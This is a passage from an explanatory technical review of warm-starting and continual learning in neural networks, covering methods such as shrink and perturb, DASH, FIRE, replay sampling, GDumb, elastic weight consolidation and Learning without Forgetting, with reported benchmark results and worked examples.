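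Shrink and perturb recovered about half of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about a third on Tiny-ImageNet. Recycling and L2-init recovered almost nothing. Resetting the head helped only VGG-16, whose final layers hold 18 per cent of its weights. Head resets became popular in reinforcement learning, where the final layers can hold nearly 90 per cent of the weights, so resetting them is close to resetting the whole network.

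### Why restoring the ability to fit is not enough

Neuron recycling and L2-init come from research on networks that can no longer lower their training loss. Lee and colleagues' warm-started networks could still lower theirs, so they didn't have the problem these methods fix. A network that fits new examples faster may just be memorising them faster.

Recycling also targets the wrong units. It selects units that hardly respond, but units that hold memorised details of old pictures are active whenever those pictures appear, so no activity threshold will identify them. If a warm start generalises poorly because of what the network has already fitted, a remedy has to change the weights that encode it.

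L2-init does change those weights, but slowly and in competition with the training loss. In Shin and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 in 50 chunks, it left the accuracy of a ResNet-18 almost unchanged, at 64.2 per cent against 64.1 for a plain warm start and 66.8 for retraining. With VGG-16 it recovered most of the gap, reaching 82.8 per cent against 78.9 for the warm start and 84.2 for retraining, but the last round took about 194,000 steps, compared with about 21,000 from scratch. Resetting layers did not help, and it lowered the accuracy of a perceptron from 56.4 to 53.8 per cent.

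These methods can still help when the warm-started network has trouble fitting the training data. A developer can check for this by comparing its final training accuracy with that of a network trained from scratch. If both are near 100 per cent and only test accuracy differs, methods designed to restore trainability are unlikely to help.

### DASH: shrinking by direction

Shrink and perturb treats weights that encode useful features the same way as weights that encode memorised details. In Shin and colleagues' theory, the ideal starting point would keep every learned feature and forget every memorised example. In the cat picture example, such a model would begin the second round with the ear feature learned but all 60 whisker pictures unfitted, so it would learn the whisker feature too. Over two rounds it would fit 100 + 60 = 160 pictures, more than the warm start's 130 but far fewer than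 the 300 for retraining. Shin and colleagues prove that this ordering holds under their assumptions.

A real network has no list of which weights hold features and which hold noise. Their method, Direction-Aware SHrinking or DASH, estimates this from the gradient. It runs once each time a new chunk arrives:

1. Go through the chunks from oldest to newest, including the new one. For each chunk, compute the gradient of the loss at the current weights.
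2. Keep a running average of these gradients. With the usual setting α = 0.3, each new gradient counts for 0.3 and the average so far for 0.7, so recent chunks count most.
3. For each unit, take its incoming weights θ and the matching part G of the averaged gradient. Compute the cosine of the angle between θ and −G, the direction in which training would move the weights.
4. Multiply the unit's weights by this cosine, or by a floor λ if the cosine is smaller than λ.

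Suppose a unit's weights are (3, 4) and the negative gradient is (4, 3). The cosine between them is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96, so DASH multiplies the weights by 0.96, giving (2.88, 3.84). If the negative gradient were (4, −3), the cosine would be 0, and a floor of 0.05 would shrink the weights to (0.15, 0.2). Scaling by a positive number doesn't change the direction of the weight vector, but a short vector is easier to turn, so training can quickly change what the unit responds to. In convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, DASH scales each filter between one input channel and one output channel separately.

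The reasoning is that a real feature of a class keeps turning up in new data, so the gradient keeps pushing in the direction the unit has already learned. The background of one old photograph doesn't recur, so nothing pushes that way. As evidence, Shin and colleagues report that the cosine and test accuracy both rose with the amount of training data in a small image network. They also report that a ResNet regained its accuracy on old images within a few epochs after DASH, faster than after uniform shrinking to the same floor, with or without noise. Neither result shows directly that the strongly shrunk units had memorised noise.

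Shin and colleagues tested DASH on their 50-chunk streams. The table gives a ResNet-18's final test accuracy in per cent, with the number of training steps in the last round in brackets.

| Dataset | From scratch | Plain warm start | Shrink and perturb | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | 25.7 (30,237) | 9.6 (3,388) | 34.3 (13,815) | 46.1 (8,341) |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.5 (10,557) | 25.1 (1,173) | 50.1 (4,926) | 58.0 (3,519) |
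| CIFAR-10 | 67.3 (5,161) | 63.5 (1,173) | 81.3 (5,395) | 84.1 (6,490) |
| SVHN | 86.3 (5,552) | 84.0 (938) | 92.7 (3,597) | 93.7 (5,161) |

DASH had the highest accuracy on all four datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet and CIFAR-100, it needed at most about a third as many steps as training from scratch. On CIFAR-10, it averaged 3,454 steps per round, compared with 2,916 from scratch.

Results varied more with other networks. A VGG-16 on Tiny-ImageNet reached 40.3 per cent from scratch, 44.3 per cent with DASH and 36.6 per cent with shrink and perturb. A perceptron on CIFAR-10 scored between 56.3 and 57.4 per cent with all four procedures. On CIFAR-100, the perceptron scored two points higher with DASH than from scratch, but DASH took about 52,000 steps per round on average, roughly four times as many. DASH's settings mattered little. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, every combination of four values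 of α and three values of λ gave a final accuracy between 83.2 and 84.3 per cent.

These runs used no augmentation, weight penalty or learning-rate schedule, so any method that discourages overfitting had a lot of room to improve the results. In this setting, DASH beat a fresh network by 16.8 points on CIFAR-10. With a full recipe, it came close to training from scratch but did not beat it, so a developer with a well-tuned pipeline should not expect a similar gain.

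### FIRE: evening out the weights

DASH needs gradients from all the data, and shrink and perturb needs a well-chosen λ. *FIRE* proposes an edit that uses only the weights themselves. It treats the choice of starting weights as a trade-off between stability, meaning that the network keeps what it knows, and plasticity, and gives each a measure that can be computed from a layer's weight matrix W. Stability is high when the edited matrix W̃ is close to the old one, so its measure is the sum of the squared differences:

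‖W − W̃‖²

The measure for plasticity is the distance of W̃ from a matrix whose columns all have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other:

‖W̃ᵀW̃ − I‖²

Here I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Such a matrix stretches no direction more than another, and starting weights like this are known to suit training. FIRE looks for the matrix that makes the second quantity exactly zero while changing the first as little as possible. This is a classical problem with an exact solution:

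W̃ = W (WᵀW)^(−1/2)

Any matrix can be described as a set of directions and an amount by which it stretches each one. FIRE keeps the directions and sets all the amounts to 1. Computing the solution exactly is slow for large matrices, so FIRE uses an approximation called the Newton–Schulz iteration. It divides W by its norm to get a first estimate X, and then repeats

X ← 1.5 X − 0.5 X XᵀX

Each pass changes every stretch s to 1.5s − 0.5s³. If a layer stretches one direction ten times as much as another, the two stretches are 0.995 and 0.0995 after division by the norm. The larger one is already close to 1. The smaller one rises to 0.149, 0.221, 0.327, 0.473 and 0.656 in five passes, and reaches 0.998 after eight. FIRE then multiplies the matrix by a constant that depends on the layer's shape, to keep the signals at a suitable size. In transformers, it treats only the query and key matrices,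 which determine how strongly each part of the input attends to the others, because the researchers found no clear benefit from treating the rest.

The FIRE paper proves, under simplifying assumptions about the inputs, that reducing the second quantity limits the curvature of the loss, keeps the rank of the features high and stops units from becoming inactive. The proof gives only limited support for better generalisation, because Lee and colleagues found no consistent link between feature rank or inactive units and test accuracy. The evidence for FIRE is therefore mainly experimental. FIRE also returns the weights to a fixed size, so some of its benefit may come from a higher effective learning rate.

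The image experiments used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a VGG-16 on Tiny-ImageNet and a ViT-Tiny on CIFAR-100. In the warm-start test, each network trained for 1,000 epochs on a tenth of the images and then for 100 epochs on all of them. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, FIRE beat every other method, including shrink and perturb, DASH, neuron recycling and L2-init. With the ViT-Tiny on CIFAR-100, DASH beat FIRE, while shrink and perturb did about as well as FIRE. The researchers suggest that using the data to guide the edits may be especially useful for transformers.

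They then added the data in ten equal stages. FIRE again led on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet and was about level with the best alternatives on CIFAR-100. Accuracy fell sharply right after each full reset or DASH edit, but only slightly or not at all after FIRE. The same was true when new classes arrived in 20 phases. This would help a developer who keeps one model in service while it trains, since the model stays usable right after the edit. On a VGG-16 with Tiny-ImageNet, FIRE's edit took 0.06 seconds, compared with 0.002 for shrink and perturb and 69 for DASH. It used 55 megabytes of graphics memory, compared with 2,834 for DASH.

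The comparison is limited by its lack of data augmentation, which Shin and colleagues also left out, and by the few shrink factors tried for shrink and perturb. These kept between 80 and 20 per cent of the old weights, and 20 per cent was best for every network in the warm-start and ten-stage tests. Shin and colleagues kept only 5 per cent on Tiny-ImageNet, so trying smaller values might have narrowed FIRE's lead.

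### When re-initialisation helps

Editing the weights can also help a network that trains on one fixed dataset. Ash and Adams trained a ResNet on all of CIFAR-10 for twenty rounds, applied shrink and perturb after each, and found that accuracy rose slightly. The edit must therefore act as regularisation as well as a repair for warm starts.

Zaidi and colleagues examined this by training more than 15,000 image models. They divided a fixed budget of epochs into stages and edited the weights between stages, so every method used about the same amount of computation. The table shows a ResNet-18's test accuracy in per cent, with no edit and with shrink and perturb, as they added the parts of a standard training recipe one by one.

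| Recipe | CIFAR-10, no edit | CIFAR-10, shrink and perturb | CIFAR-100, no edit | CIFAR-100, shrink and perturb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, nothing else | 83.8 | 88.8 | 55.5 | 63.1 |
| Plus augmentation | 92.5 | 93.1 | 70.8 | 71.9 |
| Plus falling learning rate | 92.8 | 94.1 | 71.2 | 75.4 |
| Plus weight penalty | 95.0 | 94.7 | 77.9 | 77.5 |

With the bare recipe, the edit raised accuracy by 5 points on CIFAR-10 and almost 8 on CIFAR-100, but with the full recipe it made no difference. Repeating the edit over any number of stages from 2 to 25 improved accuracy with the bare recipe, whereas with the full recipe accuracy fell steadily as the number of stages increased.

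Zaidi and colleagues suspect that the weight penalty and the edit overlap because both keep the weights small. Without a penalty, the weight norm rose throughout ordinary training, while shrink and perturb lowered it at regular intervals. With a penalty, all the methods ended at similar norms. This fits the effective-learning-rate explanation, but that explanation can't be complete, because the edit helped again when some labels were wrong.

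They replaced the labels of 20 or 40 per cent of the training images with random ones and kept the full recipe. Shrink and perturb then improved accuracy on all three datasets, and it helped more when more labels were wrong. On Tiny-ImageNet with 40 per cent random labels, it gained more than 15 points when they combined it with self-distillation, which trains the network partly to match the predictions it made at the end of the previous stage. Layer-wise re-initialisation did even better than shrink and perturb on noisy labels, although it had done worse with the bare recipe. This is possibly because networks learn mislabelled examples late and in their deeper layers, which this method resets most often. Tuning the number of epochs to limit overfitting did not close the gap.

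Shrink and perturb also made the full recipe less sensitive to its training settings. With a learning rate of 0.005 and no weight penalty, ordinary training reached only 67.6 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100, but shrink and perturb stayed above 73 per cent at every setting tested. This matters to anyone who updates a model every week and cannot retune it each time.

Zaidi and colleagues did not test data that arrives over time, and they leave open whether shrink and perturb still helps a warm start under strong regularisation. Shin and colleagues partly answer this. Using a full recipe on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they found shrink and perturb unsuitable, probably because it discarded useful features when the network had memorised little. Lee and colleagues found that it gave a large benefit on top of augmentation and a weight penalty, but that was after their harshest warm start. These results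 favour editing the weights when the recipe is plain or the early labels are unreliable. For clean data and a well-tuned recipe, the learning-rate reset is the better first choice.

### Keeping a slow copy and a fast copy

A one-off edit always throws away something, and the network then spends time recovering it. Lee and colleagues tried to avoid this by training two copies of the network, which they call the Hare and the Tortoise. Their inspiration was a theory of the brain in which the hippocampus records new experiences quickly and the neocortex absorbs them slowly. The training works as follows:

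1. The fast copy, θ_fast, takes ordinary gradient steps on each minibatch.
2. After every step, the slow copy moves a little towards it:

θ_slow ← μ × θ_slow + (1 − μ) × θ_fast

3. At regular intervals, the fast copy's weights go back to those of the slow copy.

Predictions come from the slow copy. Lee and colleagues used μ = 0.999 for images and reset the fast copy every ten epochs. If the fast copy jumps to a new position and stays there, the slow copy covers 0.1 per cent of the distance in one step and about 63 per cent in 1,000 steps. Ten epochs of CIFAR-10 with minibatches of 256 are about 1,950 steps, so the slow copy would have covered about 86 per cent by the next reset. It therefore follows lasting changes in the fast copy but hardly moves when the fast copy briefly fits one unusual batch. The reset then removes any changes in the fast copy that the slow copy has not absorbed.

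In warm-start tests with augmentation and a weight penalty, this method beat shrink and perturb, head resets and a fresh network on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and on CIFAR-100 with a ViT-Tiny. Some of that lead may come from averaging the weights, since a slow copy without any resets also improved accuracy, especially for the ViT-Tiny, and the resets improved it further. Shrink and perturb worked better on Tiny-ImageNet with VGG-16, where the warm start did the most damage. A slow copy that starts from badly damaged weights keeps most of the damage, so a larger change to the weights is probably necessary there.

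Lee and colleagues then fed the networks ten chunks of data, with the share of random labels falling from half to none. With all the old data available, the two-copy method again did best on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, without the sudden drops that follow a re-initialisation, and shrink and perturb again did better on Tiny-ImageNet. When the networks could keep only 5,000 examples, the two-copy method stayed strong on the CIFAR datasets, but shrink and perturb lost some of its lead on Tiny-ImageNet, because a network with shrunken weights has to relearn from data and can't relearn from examples that have been discarded.

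## Choosing how much old data to keep

A better learning rate or an edit to the weights helps a warm-started network learn from its training set, but neither replaces examples that the developer no longer has. A developer may keep all the old data, a sample of it, or none, depending on cost and on the rules that apply.

### Ten chunks of ImageNet

Shen, Yin and colleagues (2024) compared these options on one data stream in *Step Out and Seek Around*. They split ImageNet at random into ten equal chunks and trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on them in turn. Each round started from the previous round's weights and used the same training recipe. A network trained from scratch on all ten chunks reached 77.30 per cent accuracy on test images.

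| Old data available | Method | Accuracy after ten chunks (%) | Gap to the run from scratch (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Plain warm start | 77.61 | +0.31 |
| 20,000 images | iCaRL | 62.06 | −15.24 |
| 20,000 images | DER++ | 60.56 | −16.74 |
| None | Elastic weight consolidation | 60.17 | −17.13 |
| None | Plain warm start | 59.91 | −17.39 |
| Average features of each category | Shen and colleagues' method | 68.30 | −9.00 |

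When trained on all the old data as well as the new, the warm-started network trailed the fresh one by 1.15 points after two chunks and 1.42 after three, then overtook it at the eighth. This agrees with the earlier finding that the gap shrinks as the first portion of data grows. The result doesn't show that warm starting saves computation, because both networks were trained with the same recipe on the same data. Shrink and perturb changed the final accuracy by less than a point, with or without the old data.

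iCaRL and DER++ are published methods that combine replay with a penalty for changing the network's earlier outputs. Their 20,000 stored images gained them about 2 points at most over a plain warm start. That is less than 2 per cent of ImageNet's 1.2 million images, or 20 per category. The stream was also stationary, so each new chunk already contained every category, with about six times as many images as the store. The problem here was less that categories disappeared than that each round fitted only a tenth of the data. A network trained from scratch on the tenth chunk alone scored 50.01. Nine earlier rounds of warm starts therefore added about 10 points to what one chunk could teach, while training on all ten together added 27.

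Shen and colleagues' own method stores no old images. For each category it keeps the average of the features that enter the last layer, and it penalises the network for moving a new image's features away from that average. It also trains the network partly to match the previous network's predictions. The weight on matching starts at the share of the data that is old, 0.9 in the tenth round, and falls to 0.5 by the end of the round. Together the two techniques removed almost half of the gap, and adding the 20,000 stored images raised accuracy further, to 69.98 per cent. When all the old data was available, matching the old predictions lowered accuracy in the early rounds, from 63.01 to 59.80 per cent after two chunks, because a network trained on one chunk gives poor predictions to learn from when the chunk itself is available.

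### How the benefit grows with the amount replayed

Shen and colleagues tested nothing between 2 per cent of the data and all of it. *Transfer Learning and Experience Replay for Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026) covers more of that range for a different kind of network, which predicts the airflow around a car in place of a slow simulation. The network trained on about 330 car designs and then adapted to 31 cases of a new task. Compared with adaptation without replay, keeping 10 per cent of the old cases reduced the error on old designs by 16 to 21 per cent, and keeping half reduced it by 30 to 35 per cent. Keeping all of them reduced it by 36 to 42 per cent, so keeping 10 per cent gave nearly half of the full benefit.

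In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, a language model's memories also did about as well when half of their earlier training data was replayed as when all of it was. But no single percentage works in general. In the car experiment, old cases outnumbered new ones ten to one, so even a tenth of the old cases made up half of the training set. On ImageNet, the stored images were far fewer than the new images in each chunk.

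### Storing everything and training on part of it

A developer who stores all the old data still has to decide how much of it to train on at each update. *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) gave every method access to all past images but a fixed amount of computation per update. The experiment started with a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories and added another 1,000 categories over 20 updates of 60,000 images each. Each update allowed 400 training steps of 1,500 images, or 600,000 images in total. By the fifth update there were 1.5 million stored images, so the network could train on at most 40 per cent of them.

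The simplest method drew images at random from everything stored, with equal numbers from each category, and used the ordinary loss. Methods that did extra work at each step got fewer steps. Distillation trains a network to match the outputs of another, in this case its own earlier version. This requires an extra pass through the old network for every image, so distillation got 267 steps. Methods that used extra computation to pick useful images got 200.

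No method consistently beat simple replay. When images of the new categories arrived in random order, the best distillation methods scored about 54.9 per cent and simple replay 55.9. When the categories arrived group by group, the scores were 64.0 and 64.9. The gap was much larger on photographs of landmarks in order of upload date, with a budget of 100 steps per update, where distillation scored 26.4 per cent and simple replay 35.7. Choosing images by clustering also did worse than choosing them at random once the computation for clustering counted against the budget. Most corrections for the output layer's bias towards recent categories did worse too, perhaps because equal sampling already removes much of that bias.

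The gap between distillation and simple replay depends partly on the computation budget. On the landmark photographs, distillation ended 11.4 points behind with 40 steps per update but only 3.9 behind with 400. A developer with plenty of computation might therefore find a use for distillation, though Prabhu and colleagues found no budget at which it came out ahead.

Three sampling rules that need little compute gave similar results: uniform sampling, equal sampling per category and sampling that favours recent images, although equal sampling was 2.5 points ahead of uniform sampling on one stream. Training on only the latest chunk made the network forget the original 1,000 categories completely.

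Simple replay, like every other method that updated the network along the way, was still less accurate than a single run that spent the same total budget after all the data had arrived. Training only the last layer to save computation also reduced accuracy. On the landmark photographs, it scored 23.7 points below full training, even with three times as many steps. With a stronger starting network that had also been pre-trained on a billion Instagram images, the gap was 9.5 points.

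### Weighting a small sample

When storage is limited, each stored example has to represent many discarded ones, and the developer has to decide how often to train the network on it. For example, a developer might have kept 20,000 of 900,000 old images when a new chunk of 100,000 arrives.

| Stored images' share of each minibatch | How often each stored image appears, relative to each new one |
|---|---|
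| One sixth | As often |
| Half | 5 times as often |
| Nine tenths | 45 times as often |

The first row is uniform sampling from the images at hand, so the old data counts for far less than its true share of the stream. The last row restores that share, which makes the training loss a fair estimate of the loss on all million images. But the network then sees the same 20,000 images so often that it may memorise them. Uniform sampling with each stored image's loss multiplied by 45 has the same effect on the average gradient as the last row. An even split between old and new data is a common compromise, and Tamajo and colleagues used it in their experiments on forgetting by class.

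Storing all 900,000 old images avoids this trade-off. Half of each minibatch can still come from old data, but each update can draw a different random subset, so the network has less opportunity to memorise particular images.

### Which examples the network forgets first

Some old examples need replay more than others. Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024), in *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, trained ResNet-18 networks on half of CIFAR-100's categories for 100 epochs and then on the other half for another 100. They defined an example's learning speed as the share of first-stage epochs in which the network classified it correctly. An image that the network gets right from the 11th epoch onwards has a speed of 0.9, and one it gets right only from the 71st has a speed of 0.3.

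Without replay, the networks mostly remembered the images they had learned early and forgot those they had learned late. Across ten networks, the share that remembered an image had a correlation of 0.995 with the image's average learning speed. Hacohen and Tuytelaars calculated this after averaging over groups of images, which removes most of the scatter, so learning speed predicts less precisely whether a single image is remembered. The order was the same with replay. When the researchers raised the stored share of the first half from 4 to 12 and then 40 per cent, the networks kept most of what they had remembered before and also retained images they had learned more slowly.

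This suggests storing the examples that replay helps the network remember. The network will probably remember the quickest-learned images without replay and forget the slowest-learned even with it. Hacohen and Tuytelaars's selection method, Goldilocks, discards a percentage of the quickest- and slowest-learned images and samples at random from the rest. They compared it with random choice and two older methods. Herding picks images whose features are close to their category's average, and GSS picks images by how much their gradients differ. The table shows average accuracy in per cent over both halves of the categories.

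| Selection | CIFAR-10, 4% stored | CIFAR-10, 40% stored | CIFAR-100, 4% stored | CIFAR-100, 40% stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.67 | 95.03 | 69.03 | 79.24 |
| Herding | 88.41 | 94.53 | 71.07 | 78.97 |
| GSS | 85.28 | 95.55 | 64.15 | 80.11 |
| Goldilocks | 88.99 | 96.03 | 71.53 | 80.62 |

Herding beat random choice only when the store was small, and GSS beat it only when the store was large. Hacohen and Tuytelaars attribute this to how quickly a network learns different images. The network learns early the typical images that herding favours, but with little replay it struggles to remember even those. With a large store, it remembers the easy images, so the space is better used for the harder ones that GSS favours.

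Goldilocks beat random choice by 1.0 to 2.5 points, while storing ten times as many random images gained 7.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.2 on CIFAR-100. The amount of old data mattered much more than how it was chosen. In these tests the network was given which half of the categories each test image came from, which makes the task easier, but the results without this information were qualitatively similar. In the car experiment, choosing diverse cases instead of random ones also made little difference, increasing the error reduction by only 1 to 2 percentage points.

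For Goldilocks, the best percentages of examples to discard hardly changed when Hacohen and Tuytelaars replaced the second task with different categories, rotated images or random labels. A developer can therefore choose the sample before knowing what the next chunk contains. But measuring learning speed takes several epochs, so the method doesn't suit a stream that the network sees only once. Verwimp and colleagues use a related idea when all the old data is available, giving the easiest and hardest examples less weight during training.

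### GDumb: training on the stored sample alone

A method with a small store still trains on every new example as it arrives, so it ought to learn something from the examples that it then discards. Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, in *GDumb*, had earlier tested this with a method designed to learn nothing from them. *FETCH* (2024) describes the procedure:

1. Set aside a memory with a fixed number of slots, and fill it from the stream.
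2. When the memory is full and an example of a new category arrives, remove an example of the largest category to make room.
3. After each task, train a new network from scratch using only the examples in memory.

A memory with 1,000 slots holds 100 examples of each of ten categories. After ten more categories arrive, it holds 50 of each, and the network trained on the earlier set no longer exists.

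GDumb nevertheless outperformed many methods designed to prevent forgetting. If a method trains on the whole stream and does no better than a network that saw only the final memory, training on the discarded data had no measurable benefit. According to *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024), GDumb's central claim is that a baseline using only the latest memory can fully match the performance of continual learning methods. The 2024 paper also found that in online learning, where a network sees each example only once, fixed random transformations of the raw pixels gave better features than networks trained on the stream.

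The result reflects the benchmarks as much as the methods. Prabhu, Torr and Dokania argue that some common assumptions simplify the problem so much that it has very little practical importance. Earlier tests generally didn't limit computation at each step, which is the only reason GDumb can start again after every task. Prabhu and colleagues later called it "degenerate but well-performing" for this reason.

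GDumb's success probably doesn't extend to large datasets with a small memory. On Shen and colleagues' ImageNet stream, it would have trained a fresh network on 20,000 images. A fresh network trained on a chunk about six times that size scored 50 per cent, while a warm start with no old data reached 59.91 per cent. The warm-started network had learned something from the discarded images, even though it lost much of what it could have learned.

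### Elastic weight consolidation

If no old data remains, the developer can try to limit what new training changes. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds a penalty to the loss on the new data:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

- L_B(θ) is the ordinary loss on the new data.
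- θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*ᵢ is its value when training on the old data ended. The squared difference grows as the weight moves away.
- Fᵢ measures how much weight i matters to the old data.
- λ sets the importance of the old data relative to the new.

The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, and Fᵢ makes the spring stiffer for weights that matter more. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) gives the usual definition of Fᵢ as the average, over the old examples, of the squared gradient of the log-probability that the network assigns to the label. The developer computes Fᵢ once, before discarding the data, then stores two extra numbers for every weight, Fᵢ and the old value.

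Near a minimum, F approximates the curvature of the old loss. EWC therefore minimises the same sum as cumulative training, but with a parabola in place of the old loss. The two-weight model from the discussion of forgetting shows how this works. Its old example has input (1, 0) and target 1, and its weights start at (1, 0). With a loss of half the squared error, the curvature is 1 along w₁ and 0 along w₂. The new example has input (1, 1) and target 0, so the total is

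½(w₁ + w₂)² + (λ/2)(w₁ − 1)²

Both terms are zero at (1, −1), the pair of weights that fits both examples. Plain training on the new example stopped at (0.5, −0.5). If both weights had equally stiff springs and λ were 2, training would stop at (0.75, −0.25), and the network would get both examples wrong, predicting 0.75 for the old one and 0.5 for the new one.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern in a network that learned to read handwritten digits. Each new task rearranged the pixels of every image in a different fixed way. With plain training, the network forgot earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved the first task but left the network unable to learn the second properly. With EWC, it remembered the first and learned the second. In a test with ten Atari games, a program without EWC never learned to play more than one game at a time, whereas a program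 with EWC learned several.

EWC works less well when old predictions depend on combinations of weights, because its approximate penalty treats each weight separately. Suppose the old example has input (1, 1) and target 1, and the weights are (0.5, 0.5). The old prediction depends only on the sum of the weights, but F is 1 for both, so the penalty resists any change to either. If the new example has input (1, 0) and target 1, the weights (1, 0) fit both examples. With λ = 1, EWC instead reaches (0.75, 0.5), where the old prediction is 1.25 and the new one is 0.75.

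F also gives little weight to examples the network has learned well. If the network gives the correct category a probability of 0.99, the squared error in the output-layer gradient is 0.0001. At a probability of 0.6 it is 0.16, 1,600 times as large. When a network fits nearly all its old data, the penalty on changing its weights is therefore weak and depends mostly on the few examples it fits poorly, so λ has to be larger to compensate. On the ImageNet stream, EWC gained only 0.26 points over a plain warm start. Shen and colleagues suspect a different cause there, which is that EWC assumes each round of training has converged, and theirs had not.

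### Learning without Forgetting

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, preserve the network's outputs instead of its weights. Their method, LwF, needs only the new images and the old network:

1. Run the new images through the old network and record the probabilities it gives to the old categories.
2. Add outputs for the new categories, with random weights.
3. Train only these new output weights until they converge.
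4. Train the whole network on the total loss, λₒ × L_old + L_new + R.

L_new is the ordinary classification loss on the new labels, and R is a small penalty on squared weights. L_old is the distillation loss. It compares the recorded probabilities y with the current ones ŷ on the same image:

L_old = −Σᵢ y′ᵢ × log ŷ′ᵢ

The sum runs over the old categories and is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. The dashes mark probabilities that the method has softened by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With T = 2, probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. This gives more influence to the smaller values, which carry information about which categories look alike. The factor λₒ, usually 1, sets the importance of the old outputs.

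When a network that can recognize cats and dogs is trained on foxes, the old network might score a fox picture 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". These scores are useless as labels, but they show how the old outputs respond to features that foxes share with cats and dogs. If training must roughly preserve these scores, it can change the features only in ways that keep those responses about the same.

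Li and Hoiem found that LwF preserved old skills far better than plain fine-tuning and usually learned the new task better too, while training only slightly more slowly. Its weakness is that the new images may sample the old domain poorly, since holding the outputs steady on foxes may not keep them steady on pictures unlike any fox. *PRIME* (Qin, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which uses LwF to update a classifier of encrypted network traffic without old data, also describes the method as highly constrained by how related the tasks are. The relative sizes of the datasets matter as well. A-LTM, a nearly identical method from the same period, started from a small old dataset and added a large one, and its developers concluded that the old data was necessary. Li and Hoiem had started from a network trained on a large dataset and added smaller ones, which they consider the more realistic case.

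### Where both methods fail

*A Methodology-Oriented Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Incremental Deep Neural Networks* (2024) tested both methods on handwritten digits in three settings. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Network knows which task each image belongs to | Same categories, new kinds of input | New categories, choice among all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training on all data | 96.28 | 97.65 | 98.05 |
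| No protection | 80.95 | 77.91 | 18.37 |
| EWC | 95.06 | 95.05 | 24.94 |
| LwF | 68.75 | 73.20 | 23.05 |

EWC came within 3 points of joint training when the categories stayed the same or the network knew the task. When the network had to choose among all the categories, EWC fell 73 points short. LwF did worse than no protection in the first two settings, possibly because the network could learn little about the other tasks from one task's images.

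The output layer explains much of the failure with new categories. EWC holds the weights for "cat" near their old values, but the weights for "fox" have no old values, so training on foxes alone can still raise the fox score unchecked. LwF preserves the balance between "cat" and "dog", but its loss on old outputs doesn't compare either of them with "fox". Storing a few cat images would supply that comparison. In the experiments of *Class-incremental learning* (2020), ordinary fine-tuning with a small store of old images (2,000 in total or 20 per category) beat both LwF and weight penalties like EWC's.

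Newer tests of EWC have given similar results. In *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026), the standard version scored between 4 and 42 per cent when new categories arrived without stored examples. Methods that store no examples do better when old categories keep coming back. In *Class-Incremental Learning with Repetition* (2023), which varied how often categories recurred in later chunks, LwF caught up with replay on Tiny-ImageNet, then overtook it as repetition increased.

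Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Analytic Incremental Learning for Sound Source Localization with Imbalance Rectification*, measured how far incremental methods fall short of joint training. Their network estimates which of 360 directions a sound comes from. The data arrived in ten stages, most of which mixed 30 new directions with 30 earlier ones. Joint training located 93.5 per cent of clean test sounds to within five degrees. iCaRL, which stores old examples, reached 85.8 per cent. LwF, which stores none, reached 76.7 per cent, 16.8 points below joint training, even though many directions recurred.

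Storing old examples did not always give better results, however. When Fan and colleagues trained the same networks on clean recordings and tested them on moderately noisy ones, iCaRL, which stores examples, dropped to 46.1 per cent, while LwF, which does not, dropped only to 61.4. Joint training scored 73.2.

Fan and colleagues' own method reached 89.0 per cent on clean sounds and 69.0 per cent on the noisy ones without keeping any recordings. It freezes the feature layers after the first stage and fits the last layer by weighted linear regression. The exact solution to this regression depends on the data only through certain sums over the examples, with one set of sums per direction. The method keeps these sums and adds to them as data arrives, so the last layer is the same as if it had been fitted to every recording at once.

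### What storage costs, and when rules decide

Prabhu and colleagues compared the costs of storage and training for CLEAR, a collection of images for testing continual learning. Storing all of it in Google's cloud costs at most 6 cents a month, while one training run of about 300,000 steps costs around $100, enough to pay for more than a century of storage. Keeping a small sample of old data costs almost nothing. In *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (2026), about 100 examples from each of 15 tasks took up 3 megabytes.

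However, if each update goes through all the data so far, it takes more computation than the last. In the earlier example of ten equal chunks, this meant processing 55 chunks' worth of examples, against 10 when training on only the newest chunk each time. If each update after the first matches the new chunk with an equal number of old examples, the total is 19. Where the law and licences allow it, the sensible default is therefore to store everything and train on a random part of it, sized to fit the computing budget.

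Developers sometimes can't choose how much old data to keep. Li and Hoiem note that old data may be proprietary or may never have been recorded, and *FETCH* also lists licensing and privacy as obstacles. A hospital may have permission to train on a patient's scans but not to keep them. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances, so a developer who keeps a replay store has to be able to find and remove one person's examples.

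Deleting old examples doesn't remove what the network learned from them. EWC and LwF are designed to preserve the effects of data that is no longer there, so they make it harder to comply with an erasure rule that covers the model as well as the files. The surest way to comply with such a rule is to retrain from scratch on the remaining data.

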